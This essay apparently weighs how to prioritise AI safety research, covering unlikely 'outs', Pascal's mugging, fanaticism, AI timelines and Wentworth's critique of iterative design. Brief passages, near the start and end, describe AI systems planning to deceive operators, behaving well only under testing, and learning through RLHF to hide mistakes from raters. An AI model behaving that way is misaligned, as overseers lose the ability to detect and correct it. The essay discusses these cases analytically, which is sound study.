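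He distinguished a comfortable improbability from something that has to work for humanity to survive. He expected any successful plan to need several things to go right. Someone could reasonably start work on one of them, even if the others probably wouldn't be ready in time.

The distinction depends on which futures humanity can survive. Suppose humanity can survive in 10 out of 100 futures, and all 10 require a way to check what an AI system is trying to do. Someone who works on such a method could help in all 10. Now suppose companies keep using today's methods in only 3 of the 10. Someone who assumes that companies will keep using these methods has given up on the other 7.

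To use this test, she has to know roughly which futures are survivable. A commenter on Ladish's post warned that people in real life don't know their outs the way *Magic* players do. The outs people can think of may be a small share of those that exist, and a plan to help the known ones could wreck the rest. Suppose the known outs give humanity a 6% chance of survival and the unknown ones a 20% chance. A drastic plan that doubles the chance from known outs and halves the chance from unknown ones reduces the total from 26% to 22%. Someone who counted only the known outs would think the plan doubled humanity's chances.

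A long list of outs is also easy to overrate. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* argues that slightly overestimating each of many alternatives can make the total far too high. Twenty independent outs at 5% each would give a 64% chance that at least one works. If each really has a 1% chance, the total is 18%.

Both sides reject combining several convenient assumptions, and both want to raise humanity's chance of survival. They seem to disagree more about how well anyone can identify outs in advance. Yudkowsky expected help to come from somewhere nobody had planned for. Ladish expected that in most futures where humanity wins, some people will have found outs and played to them. But he also said he didn't currently know of any and was working on things that outs might require. Another commenter compared this preparation to tidying up a program when you don't know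 where the bugs are. In practice, it is close to what Yudkowsky recommended.

They also disagree about how people respond to a slogan. Ladish worried that too few people were trying to find good plans, and said a leading alignment researcher had lost some motivation after hearing Yudkowsky insist that every plan would fail. The commenter who warned about unknown outs thought Ladish's post would help most readers, but worried that a few might take the slogan as permission for a destructive plan. Since the commenter believed such plans are much easier to devise than successful ones, those few could outweigh the benefit. Neither offered more than anecdotes, and a survey of readers could miss the few who would take the slogan that way.

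### The assumptions in an ordinary research plan

Assumptions can also build up in a research plan even when nobody says that humanity is lost unless they are true. For example, the researcher who wants to spend two years building monitoring tools may say in her project description only that the tools will help engineers catch a dangerous system. Catching it would prevent a takeover only if several other things were also true. The probabilities here are invented.

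| Question | What the plan assumes | Chance, given the rows above |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the system? | A company that uses her tools | 60% |
| Which architecture does it have? | One that her tools can monitor | 70% |
| How much warning is there? | The tools detect a problem while people can still stop the system | 50% |
| Who listens? | Managers halt the project | 40% |

The product is 8.4%. If she estimated the tools' effect by imagining all four going well and then counted that effect in every future, she overestimated their value by a factor of about 12.

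The last row is easy to forget because it has nothing to do with engineering. In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky imagined a company whose interpretability tools suggest that a new system may be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what they can do, and nobody knows how to build one that wouldn't plan to deceive them. The warning isn't certain and rivals are close behind, so the company carries on.

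She should also check that she hasn't been too pessimistic. A company that already uses her tools has a reason to choose an architecture those tools can monitor, so the 70% might be 85%. If managers ignore the warning, a regulator might still stop the project. Giving the regulator a 30% chance of doing so raises the last row from 40% to 58%. The product is now about 15%, nearly twice as high as before.

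Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the tools are worthless if any assumption fails, which may be too harsh. Engineers might adapt them to a new architecture, or a warning that managers ignore might make them more careful next time. Suppose a plan depends on four independent assumptions, each with a 40% chance of being true, but each failure halves the plan's effect instead of eliminating it. On average, the plan keeps 24% of its full effect rather than 2.6%, so its full effect needs to be about 4 times that of the all-purpose plan to match it, rather than 39 times. If any failure still made the plan worthless, raising one of the four probabilities from 40% to 60% would only increase the 2.6% to 3.8%. The researcher may therefore gain more by making her tools easy to adapt than by trying to make any one of her assumptions more likely to come true.

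## How much weight very improbable scenarios deserve

A plan that depends on ten independent assumptions, each with a 40% chance of being true, has about a one in 10,000 chance of working. Its author can still defend it by pointing to the stakes. If humanity avoids AI takeover, trillions of people might one day live good lives, so even a one in 10,000 chance of helping can look worth devoting a career to. By this reasoning, a large enough payoff can make up for any chance of success, however small.

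### Pascal's mugging

The best-known example of this problem is Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007 and Bostrom (2009) turned into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay him back many times over the next day. Pascal doesn't trust him. The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion.

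Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life in exchange for it. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, so the expected payoff is 100 happy days. He can find no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over his wallet.

The mugger's victim could have objected to his rule of choosing whatever has the highest expected value. Or he could have kept the rule and objected to the numbers, since he gave a probability before he knew how much the mugger would promise. Much of the philosophical debate is about the rule.

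### The case for fanaticism

Fanaticism, in this debate, is the view that any sure good is worse than a nonzero chance, however small, of a large enough finite good.

Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, compares three charities. Charity A will certainly save one life. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, and Charity Z has a 1 in 10^26 chance of saving 10^27 people. B and Z both save ten lives in expectation, so a donor who maximises expected value prefers either of them to A. Choosing B seems reasonable, but many people find it absurd to let someone die in order to fund Z.

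Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues for the view without assuming that people should maximise expected value. One of its arguments comes from Nick Beckstead, and Beckstead and Thomas (2023) present it as a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works 99.9% of the time. She accepts, and he keeps offering swaps. Each one multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of working by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. She makes 50,000 swaps and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

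If each ticket was better than the one before, the last seems to be better than the first, and that conclusion is fanaticism. Wilkinson accepts that someone might reasonably refuse one of the swaps instead, but his stronger arguments are about what else that person would have to believe.

Kosonen explains a related argument using a distant planet. The numbers here are invented. Suppose you can either create one happy life for certain or take a 1% chance of creating 101. The planet, which you can't affect, has a 1% chance of containing no happy lives and a 0.99% chance of containing each number from 1 to 100. Your gamble pays off exactly when the planet has none.

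| Happy lives in both places | Chance if you play safe | Chance if you gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99% |
| Each number from 2 to 100 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 101 | 0.99% | 1% |

The gamble moves 0.01% of the probability from a total of 1 to a total of 101 and changes nothing else, so it is better. If a planet you can't affect has no bearing on what you should do, the gamble must also be better when you ignore the planet. The same construction works for a one-in-a-trillion chance if the payoff exceeds a trillion lives.

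People who reject fanaticism have to let remote facts, or their uncertainty about them, influence their choices. Wilkinson imagines such a donor, who doesn't know how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. With the right kind of uncertainty, she has to judge a long shot better than a sure good. But she knows that if she settled the question through years of archaeology, she would no longer judge the long shot better, whatever she found. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

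Kosonen, one critic of the argument, shows that the principle of ignoring remote uncertainty leads to contradictions once a gamble can have infinitely many outcomes. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson has since defended a version of his argument against two other philosophers.

Most people reject fanaticism simply because it seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when it had a 1 in 1 million chance. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* answers that the case against fanaticism gets stronger with reflection. One of his concerns is the St Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, but every actual prize is finite. A fanatic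 would therefore swap any prize she won, however large, for another game.

### What each position costs

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles falls into at least one of three categories. One of these, which they call recklessness, is nearly the same view as fanaticism.

| Position | Response to the devil | A cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | Accept every swap | Any chance of an infinite payoff beats every finite one |
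| Timidity | Refuse some swap, however many years it adds | Unaffected events far away can change which choice is best |
| Non-transitivity | Call every swap an improvement, but deny that the last ticket beats the first | "Better than" no longer carries over from one comparison to the next |

In one thought experiment about recklessness, a civilisation has to choose between building an excellent utopia and looking for a way to create infinite value. Its scientists are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. Reckless leaders would probably still put nearly everything into the search, and no number of failures would stop them as long as there was some small chance of success.

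People may adopt an upper limit on value to avoid betting on remote possibilities, but this form of timidity can also lead to such bets. Suppose the people of a near-perfect society believe that their ancestors lived equally well, apart from a slim chance that someone faked the historical records. If the records are accurate, the world's total value is already close to the limit, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. On the timid view, it might then be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the records were faked.

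Being unsure which position is right may not help someone avoid recklessness. Some philosophers think people should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, by maximising expected utility across moral theories. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under fairly weak further assumptions, anyone who does this and gives a reckless theory any credence will have reckless preferences. They point out that this could equally be a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, finds a similar difficulty with rejecting fanaticism, arguing that the intuitions against it are untenable in their full generality.

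### Ignoring very small probabilities

The simplest way to deal with the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this rule partly because people live only once, so they can't rely on long shots that might work out well on average over millions of lifetimes.

A rule for ignoring very small probabilities needs a threshold. Monton's is about 5 in 10^16, just high enough for Pascal to refuse the mugger in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set his at 1 in 10,000, which is 200 billion times higher. A researcher who thinks her monitoring tools would reduce the risk of AI takeover by five in a million would ignore that effect under Buffon's threshold and count all of it under Monton's.

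A fixed threshold also gives wrong answers in easy cases. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large number. If there are a million possible payoffs, each has a one-in-a-million chance, so someone who ignores anything less likely than 1 in 100,000 would ignore every payoff, even though the game is worth about $500,000 on average.

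Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, in which people rank the payoffs from worst to best and ignore the least likely stretch at each end except to break ties. In Pruss's game, this removes about ten payoffs at each end and leaves the average almost unchanged.

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold leads to strange choices near it. Creating 10^80 happy lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one happy life with a probability just above it. And with a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough payoff would still beat any sure good. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure for choosing which small probabilities to ignore leads either to similarly fanatical choices or to circular preferences.

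Some defenders of ignoring tiny probabilities argue that a margin around zero is unavoidable because people can't work out exact probabilities. Wilkinson replies that people can't locate the edge of the margin exactly either. If that imprecision entitles them to ignore probabilities below twice the threshold, it also entitles them to ignore those below three times the threshold, and so on until they may ignore every probability.

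In practice, the bigger problem is deciding what to count as one risk. A chemical plant might have 1,000 parts, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an explosion. An engineer who used Buffon's threshold could dismiss the risk from each part, even though the plant has about a 1% chance of exploding.

### Correcting the estimate instead

People who accept fanaticism can still refuse to pay the mugger if they think his promise gets less believable as it gets bigger. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way early in the dialogue, when he thinks the mugger might bring him 100 livres but is much less likely to bring 20,000.

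Whether a larger promise has a higher expected value depends on how fast its probability falls. If every tenfold increase in the promise makes it 20 times less likely to come true, each increase halves its expected value. If it becomes only five times less likely, each increase doubles the expected value, so the mugger can always make the expected value high enough to justify paying by promising more.

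The economist Robin Hanson proposed that a claim's probability should fall in proportion to the number of people whose fate supposedly depends on you, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a "leverage penalty". The more people who depend on you, the fewer people can be in your position, so the less likely you are to be in it. If the mugger claims that 10^18 lives depend on Pascal, the penalty is a factor of roughly 10^18, which cancels the payoff. Yudkowsky objected that this could make people dismiss claims that are probable enough to take seriously. This matters for AI safety because, if 10^15 future people depend on what a few thousand people do about AI, the penalty would be so large that hardly any realistic evidence could overcome it.

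Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, argued more generally on its blog in 2011 that people shouldn't take expected-value estimates literally when the evidence is weak. He thought they should shrink such estimates towards a prior, as Smith and Winkler recommend for the optimizer's curse, even when there is only one option to assess.

Suppose the true effects of safety projects are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 unit and a standard deviation of 1. A researcher who receives an estimate for a new project should correct it toward that mean.

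| Estimated effect | Corrected, if the typical error is 1 unit | Corrected, if the typical error is as large as the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 500.5 | 1.001 |

A higher estimate is always better news when the measurements are good, but not in the last column, where the uncertainty grows along with the estimate. She learns almost nothing from somebody who says a project will achieve 1,000 units but could easily be wrong by 1,000.

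The result depends heavily on the normal prior, under which a project has only about one chance in 10^19 of achieving 10 units or more. Someone who starts from that prior can hardly ever recognise an outstanding project. If true effects have a heavy tail, with huge values rare but far more common than under a normal distribution, she should discount good evidence much less.

For example, suppose 99% of projects follow the distribution above and the other 1% achieve 100 units each. She receives an estimate of 100 with a typical error of 25. She should correct it to about 1.2 under the normal prior, but only to about 96 if she includes the exceptional projects. An ordinary project would rarely produce an estimate that far off, so she has probably found one of the exceptions. If the typical error is 100, though, the estimate is weak evidence, and the corrected figure is only about 2.6, compared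 with 2.0 before she saw any estimate.

The correction can fail completely if her prior has a heavier tail. When her prior probability of a given payoff falls more slowly than the payoff grows, the mugger can make his offer attractive again by naming a bigger number. She also has to trust her own estimates of the errors. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his true expected utilities, and they discuss how far this would protect him from future muggers.

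### Are AI safety choices Pascalian?

The total risk from AI isn't tiny by most experts' estimates. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among generalist forecasters. These are guesses rather than measured frequencies, and they predate today's systems. But even 0.38% is about 38 trillion times the probability Pascal gave the mugger.

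The chance that one person's work prevents a takeover is much smaller. Suppose the risk is 5% and the field can remove a tenth of it, or half a percentage point. Divided equally among the field's roughly 1,100 full-time workers, that is about 1 in 220,000 each. If the total risk is instead 0.38% and the field can remove only a hundredth of it, each person's share is about 1 in 29 million.

A narrow scenario lowers the figure further. Suppose a person whose share would be 4.5 in a million chooses a project that depends on the four independent 40% assumptions and has no extra effect when they hold. Her chance of making the difference falls to about 1 in 9 million. That makes the project a poor choice, but her chance is still far higher than the mugger's odds. Her project would have to depend on about 27 such assumptions for her chance to be that low.

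People already act on chances this small. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on causes like these to voting. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If electing the better candidate were worth $100 to each of 330 million Americans, a vote for that candidate would be worth about $550 in expectation.

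Safety engineers work with even smaller numbers. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The difference between one in a billion and one in 100 million is far too small to matter to a passenger on one flight. But for a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, the lower rate means one crash every 20 years, and the higher rate means one every two years.

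The comparison has limits. Voting takes an hour, while a career takes decades, and people who will give up a little to avoid a remote risk may not be willing to give up a lot. Small precautions can also be part of a habit that guards against a larger risk. The chance that a seat belt saves someone's life on one journey is tiny, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100.

Elections and flights also happen many times, so small effects can add up. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value consistently across a long series of decisions. Wilkinson similarly replies to Monton that although one person lives only once, the state of the world depends on countless decisions by many people, so improbable bets will eventually succeed. This reasoning works best when the bets succeed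 or fail independently, which they don't if everyone prepares for the same scenario.

People who ignore small probabilities also need to decide whether to apply their threshold to each researcher's effect or to the whole field's. If all 1,100 people ignored any effect below 1 in 100,000, they would all quit, and humanity would lose the half-percentage-point effect they could have had together. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen argues that people who ignore small probabilities should still be longtermists.

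The number of future lives at stake matters a great deal to a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, but it rarely changes how safety projects rank. Suppose one project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing takeover and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Trillions of future lives may be a reason to work on AI safety, but they don't justify choosing the first project over the second, because the same lives are at stake in both.

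### When to distrust an improbable scenario

An improbable scenario deserves suspicion if its estimated payoff grows whenever its probability shrinks. In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging," the mugger raises his offer each time Pascal doubts him. A researcher does something similar if her colleagues persuade her that her scenario is 100 times less likely than she thought and she immediately concludes that her work would achieve 100 times more in it. Her new estimate of the work's effect may be right, but it needs its own evidence. She can make such an adjustment harder by writing down her estimate of the effect before anyone discusses the probability.

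It is also a bad sign if no evidence could lower the estimate. Before handing over his wallet, Pascal could have asked the mugger to produce one livre by magic, and a refusal would have been evidence against the mugger's claim. The researcher can hide faults in a test system and see whether her monitoring tools find them. If they miss most of the faults, she should lower her estimate of the tools' effect. Someone who funds a project because it might lead to an idea nobody has imagined can't run a test like that. The chance may be real, but every failure leaves it as plausible as before, and almost any other project might also lead to such an idea.

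Finally, equally remote possibilities may favor the opposite choice. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He argues from plausible claims about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. But refusing also has a tiny chance of affecting it. Unless Pascal's descendant has reason to think that buying is more likely to help than refusing, the two possibilities cancel out and he can decide by whether he likes the man.

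Safety research can have the same problem. Publishing a new method might have a 1.1 in a billion chance of preventing a takeover and a 1.0 in a billion chance of causing one by helping a careless company build a dangerous system sooner. The net benefit is 0.1 in a billion, less than a tenth of the original 1.1, and it becomes a net harm if the true chance of causing a takeover is more than 10% higher than estimated.

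## Neglect of likely scenarios where effort seems to matter less

A leverage argument can mislead people even when it doesn't involve a remote scenario, by drawing them away from the scenario they consider most likely. Suppose a researcher has 80% credence in long timelines, where her effort would have 1 unit of effect, and 20% in short timelines, where it would have 3. Preparing for long timelines has an expected effect of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units, and preparing for short ones has an expected effect of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. She should therefore prepare for long timelines, even though her effort would matter three times as much if timelines are short.

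She makes a mistake if she compares only the 3 and the 1. This is easy to do in conversation, because "effort matters more if timelines are short" sounds like "people should work on short timelines", but the second claim also depends on the credences.

An organisation can make the same mistake permanent by turning down every proposal for the long scenario because it estimates the leverage at only 1. It will soon employ nobody who studies that scenario, so nobody will notice if the figure should have been 2. At that figure, preparing for long timelines would be worth 1.6, more than twice as much as preparing for short ones.

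### Relying on other people

A low leverage estimate often depends on an assumption about what others will do. Suppose 20 research groups could each take on a task that matters only if timelines are long. Each thinks there is a 90% chance that another group will do it, so each counts only a tenth of the task's value, and all 20 pick something else.

For there to be a 90% chance that another group does the task, each of the other 19 would need an independent chance of about 11% of doing it. But all the groups are making the same calculation, so if it persuades one to decline, it will probably persuade the rest, and nobody will do the task. A group that called the other 19 and learned that none of them would do the task should multiply its estimate of the value of doing it by ten.

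Relying on others to do a task is more reasonable when they have their own reasons to do it. A software company fixes faults that make customers leave, whether or not a safety researcher thinks the faults are important. A foundation that would fund the task only after doing the same leverage calculation as the researcher is much less dependable.

### Long timelines

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Toby Ord argues for giving long timelines more attention. He thinks most people should spread their credence over a wide range of dates rather than hold short or long timelines. Well-informed experts have disagreed for years, and he sees no good reason to assume one camp is right.

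His own median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years away. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Even people known for short timelines often put much of their credence on later dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2020 post helped start the debate about leverage, went on to co-write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which events move very fast. Kokotajlo's current forecast, which Ord divided by US presidential term, gives a 28% chance that AI reaches the level of top human experts at nearly all mental tasks during the present term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later terms.

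On these figures, someone who prepared only for the present term would ignore 72% of the probability. About 37% falls after January 2033, late enough for someone starting a doctorate this year to finish it first. Ord points out that it would also be a mistake to prepare only for the next term on the grounds that it is the most likely.

If Kokotajlo were choosing between the present term and the period after January 2033, he would need only about 1.3 times as much leverage in the present term to prefer it (37 ÷ 28), so these figures don't show that he should work on later dates. Ord gives a 20% chance to the next five years and 80% to everything after, so he would need more than four times as much leverage in the next five years. The same leverage argument can therefore justify prioritizing the earlier period under Kokotajlo's forecast but not under Ord's.

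### How far apart the forecasts are

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI control researcher, recommended focusing on short timelines in a comment on Ord's essay. His forecast of AI progress is among the faster ones.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (early 2025) | AI amounts to a new country full of geniuses | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Greenblatt (2026) | AI does all AI research and development | 25% within two and a half years, 50% within five |
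| Kokotajlo (2026) | AI matches top human experts at nearly all mental tasks | Median 2030, 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | Median 2032 |
| Ord (2026) | AI could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038, 80% range 3 to 100 years |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | AI can do all remote work | Median 2045 |

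Some of the spread comes from the definitions. AI systems could do all AI research some years before they double the rate of progress in every science, so Greenblatt and Ord disagree by less than their dates suggest. But in 2023, Kokotajlo and Erdil both estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their medians were very different even though they used the same definition. Their estimates have since moved closer together.

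Ord doesn't seem to have shortened his timelines during 2026. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from August, he said transformative AI was probably about a decade away.

The meaning of "long timelines" has also changed. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that, before ChatGPT, short timelines meant roughly 10 to 20 years. Many people who now call their timelines long expect human-level AI within the same period. Someone who neglects long timelines today may therefore neglect the 2030s and 2040s, when many of today's safety researchers will still be working.

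### What a five-year project is worth

Ord uses the example of a book to show how much a slow project's value falls if transformative AI might arrive first. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, because the author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and then allow at least another year for it to influence people. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. Even if the arrival of transformative AI would make the book worthless, the book keeps about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have.

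He had twice nearly made the opposite decision. He hesitated to write his earlier book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, because he feared AI was too close, but he now considers it one of the best things he has done. After it came out, he thought there was no time for another. He still thinks that may be true, but believes he gave the argument too much weight.

The calculation depends on the forecast. If the deadline is full automation of AI research, a book keeps only about half its value on Greenblatt's figures. Suppose a book that came out in time would achieve twice as much as the best short project. The book would be worth 1.6 times as much as the short project on Ord's figures, and about the same on Greenblatt's.

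Ord also accepts the argument from neglectedness. If neglect doubled the effect of the short project, the book would be worth only 0.8 times as much as the short project, even on his figures. He thinks neglectedness sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing late. Overall, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after she accounts for AI timelines. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can lose much of its value and still be the best.

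Ord suspects the field underrates work that needs five years or more, such as foundational research, doctorates, major career changes and rising through a government department. This also includes starting new research fields, organisations and movements, because they can keep growing for years. In 2009, he and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give much of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord hadn't heard of AI governance when Allan Dafoe told him ten years ago that he was trying to found the field. It now has hundreds of practitioners.

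Ord picked both examples knowing how they turned out, and many new organisations never grow. The examples show that a project started a decade or more ago could achieve a great deal, but not how often such projects do.

### Does work for early arrival also help later?

Greenblatt agrees with much of Ord's essay, including the broad range of dates. He favours focusing on short timelines partly because he expects them to be more dangerous and thinks most kinds of work achieve more when the danger is greater. He also believes people reason better about a situation close to their own, partly because they can picture it concretely.

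His other reason is that work aimed at early arrival should still help if AI arrives late, more than work aimed at late arrival would help if AI arrives early. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to do little harm if AI arrives late.

That could change the result for the researcher who compared 0.8 with 0.6. Suppose her work for short timelines would also have half the effect of dedicated long-timelines work if timelines are long. Its value rises to 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. If her work for long timelines would have a tenth of the effect of dedicated short-timelines work if timelines are short, its value rises only to 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.86. She should now work on short timelines, and this would still be true if the half were reduced to about a third.

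Some work stays useful longer than other work. A method for testing whether a model hides its intentions may still be useful in fifteen years if engineers can adapt it to new systems, but advice written for one company's current managers probably won't be.

Some work that prepares for advanced AI to arrive soon could do harm if it arrives later. Ord thinks that by 2035, US export controls on AI chips may have given China 13 years of added incentive to build its own chip industry. He says officials considered this danger when they drafted the controls but were focused on shorter timelines. He also thinks people who take long timelines seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please those in charge of AI companies and governments today.

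One reader objected to Greenblatt's claim about harm on similar grounds. In the reader's view, people at Anthropic and other AI companies reason that because AI could arrive soon, they should build the most advanced systems themselves and try to make them safe. That speeds up AI development, which does a lot of harm if there would otherwise have been more time. Another reader replied that Greenblatt's advice wasn't meant for employees of those companies, since nothing they did would slow the companies down.

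If a tenth of the effect of dedicated work turned into harm on long timelines, the researcher's work for short timelines would be worth 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.52, barely half of its value when it carried over well. Greenblatt says people who focus on short timelines shouldn't forget the possible downsides on longer ones, though he thinks these are usually small.

Even if work transfers well on average, it leaves some needs unmet. Fifty two-year projects can't replace one ten-year project whose steps must be done in order. Tools for monitoring today's models would be useful to an international inspectorate, but people would still have to negotiate the treaty that creates it and train its inspectors.

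### Can work for late arrival wait?

People can also cite option value to defend postponing work on scenarios where AI arrives late, but the strength of this argument depends on how long the work takes.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives in the fourth year from now, and a 4% chance that it arrives in each year from the fifth to the twenty-fourth. A project that needs ten years of sequential work can start now or later.

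| Start of the ten-year project | Finished by the end of | Chance that AI arrives after that |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 10 | 56% |
| After 2 years | Year 12 | 48% |
| After 5 years | Year 15 | 36% |
| After 10 years | Year 20 | 16% |

A two-year project that is needed only if AI arrives after year ten could start five years later and lose nothing, but the same delay would reduce the ten-year project's chance of finishing in time by over a third.

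A short delay can still be worthwhile. If the researcher spends two years on monitoring tools first, she lowers the ten-year project's chance of being ready by only 8 percentage points. Suppose her tools would have 5 units of effect if AI arrives in year four, and the ten-year project would have 1 unit if it finishes in time. She gains 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 units of expected effect and loses 0.08. Waiting also keeps her from spending years on a project that would be useless if AI arrives early.

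Repeating this choice causes a problem. After two years, forecasters may still give a 20% chance of arrival within the next few years, so another two-year project will look as good as the last one did. If she accepts five in a row, she won't start the ten-year project until year ten. Each decision may have been reasonable given the forecasts at the time, but on the original forecast, together they cut the ten-year project's chance of being ready from 56% to 16%.

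Waiting does even more harm when the work grows over time. A research field that starts with ten people and grows by 20% a year will have about 154 people after fifteen years. If it starts five years later, it will have only about 62 by the same date. Hiring can't easily make up the difference if the missing people are experienced supervisors.

The researcher can also split the work. A treaty might need ten years, but the first year may consist of one person talking to diplomats to find out which countries would object. If she funds that work now, she can postpone the expensive part without losing the year.

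Ord accepts some of the case for work on short timelines. He told Robert Wiblin in an August 2026 interview that such work had special advantages because it was more concrete and more neglected. In his essay, he also warns governments not to wait until the uncertainty clears, because they will then have time for only the crudest responses. He compares a government that picks the timeline it likes best to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. But a mayor who permanently closed every school because of the same forecast would also be planning badly, since the town will probably still be there the year after.

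### Problems that trial and error can fix

People can also neglect scenarios that aren't late. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth advised people to mostly ignore the cases where trial and error can make AI safe, since humanity probably survives those anyway.

He described several ways trial and error could fail. An AI system's abilities might jump so suddenly that its designers get only one attempt, or the system might deceive them by behaving well during tests. But the essay is mostly about less dramatic failures.

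In one of these scenarios, AI training hides problems from the people overseeing it. Wentworth imagined a software executive who rewards developers when fewer error messages appear on his screen. The developers make the software fail silently, so customers still suffer but the executive stops hearing about it. Wentworth thought reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems to produce answers that people rate highly, fixes some faults but also teaches the systems, in the same way, to make mistakes that raters overlook.

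Another problem is not knowing what to look for. Someone might ask an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator without thinking to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. The generator would pass every test and spread around the world before anyone found out. Even if an AI system warned people, they might not know enough to check the warning.

Finally, people may measure the wrong thing. Wentworth quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who contrasted easily measured goals, such as fewer reported crimes, with what people really want, such as fewer crimes. Trial and error can lower the number of reported crimes without showing whether people are safer.

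A commenter objected that Wentworth had treated trial and error as if it either works or fails. It might work to different degrees, and humanity would survive if it worked well enough. Research on RLHF could then change the outcome in close cases, either by making RLHF good enough or by revealing its failures early enough for people to find a better method.

Wentworth answered that trial and error happens without help from alignment researchers. Customers complain about faulty products, engineers fix bugs, and companies pay testers to find more. He accepted that a little extra research could sometimes decide the outcome, but he thought such cases were too rare to matter because ordinary business would nearly always either solve the problem or fall far short.

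The disagreement is about how many cases are close enough for extra effort to change the outcome. Suppose companies will complete ten rounds of trial and error before the first dangerous system arrives, and extra researchers could raise that to twelve.

| View | Chance that ten rounds are enough | Chance that twelve are enough | Gain from extra research |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 40 | 25% | 30% | 5 percentage points |
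| Half the time ten or fewer are enough, 49% of the time no number is, and 1% of the time it is from 11 to 20 | 50% | 50.2% | 0.2 percentage points |

On the view in the bottom row, trial and error is twice as likely to succeed without extra help, but extra research would achieve only a twenty-fifth as much. Anyone who wants to neglect this scenario should therefore argue that few cases are close, not just that companies usually fix their mistakes.

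The example also assumes a deadline. Another commenter pointed out that trial and error can fail without any sudden jump if a safe design needs more rounds than time allows. AI systems would also be changing throughout, so engineers might have to solve a slightly different problem in each round.

Companies may not use the time they have, either. Christiano agrees that developers must get some things right on the first critical attempt, but thinks they can learn a great deal from experiments before then. He worries that nothing forces them to. A company can sell an AI system with unsolved safety problems, though no one would open a bridge that kept collapsing in tests. If he is right, extra effort could matter for problems that trial and error may be able to fix but that companies would ordinarily leave unsolved.

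Wentworth also thought that relying on trial and error would almost certainly fail. He therefore considered the cases where it works unlikely as well as low in leverage, so he isn't neglecting a scenario he thinks is likely. A reader who follows his advice but has 80% credence that trial and error can work would be neglecting one. If she thinks her effort would have 3 units of effect where trial and error fails and 1 where it works, the expected effects are again 0.6 for the first case and 0.8 for the second.

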